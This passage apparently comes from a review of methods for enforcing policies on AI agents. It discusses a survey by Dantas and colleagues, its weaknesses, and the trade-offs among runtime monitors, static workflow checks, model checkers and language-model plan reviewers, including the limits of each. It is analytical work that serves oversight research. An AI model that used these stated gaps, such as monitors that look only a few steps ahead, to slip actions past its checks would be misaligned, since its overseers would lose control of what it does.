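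In Sah and colleagues' experiment, enforcement didn't reduce the share of tasks completed safely for either model in either domain when the verifier had the policy. This result counts against the claim that enforcement reduces that share, and it is a more serious problem than the claim's grade.

Dantas and colleagues report weaknesses in their own survey. One person selected the studies. When the researchers repeated the searches in September 2026, they found only 13 of the 38 studies again, along with ten eligible ones that the original search had missed. Fifteen of the 38 had appeared only as preprints. The survey also doesn't include the solver gate by Winston and colleagues or FORGE by Palumbo and colleagues, so its grades provide little information about either.

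Dantas and colleagues conclude that no existing approach has all of these properties at once:

- It is sound, so it never passes a violation.
- It is complete, which here means that it covers whole plans as well as single steps.
- It scales to long tasks.
- Its formulas mean what people intended.
- The agent can still do its work.

Monitors that check calls during a run can handle plans the agent makes up as it goes, but they look only one or a few steps ahead. Static checks cover every path through a workflow, but only if the workflow is fixed in advance. Model checkers can handle complicated rules about the order of events, but the number of states grows too quickly on long tasks. Language models that review plans scale well and are easy to use, but offer no guarantee.

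This describes the surveyed systems but doesn't prove the combination impossible. A company with four rules and a few orders a day hardly needs a method that scales to hundreds of steps. The conflict between faithful rules and useful agents is harder for it to avoid, because every rule it adds to stop split orders also sends some ordinary purchases to a manager.
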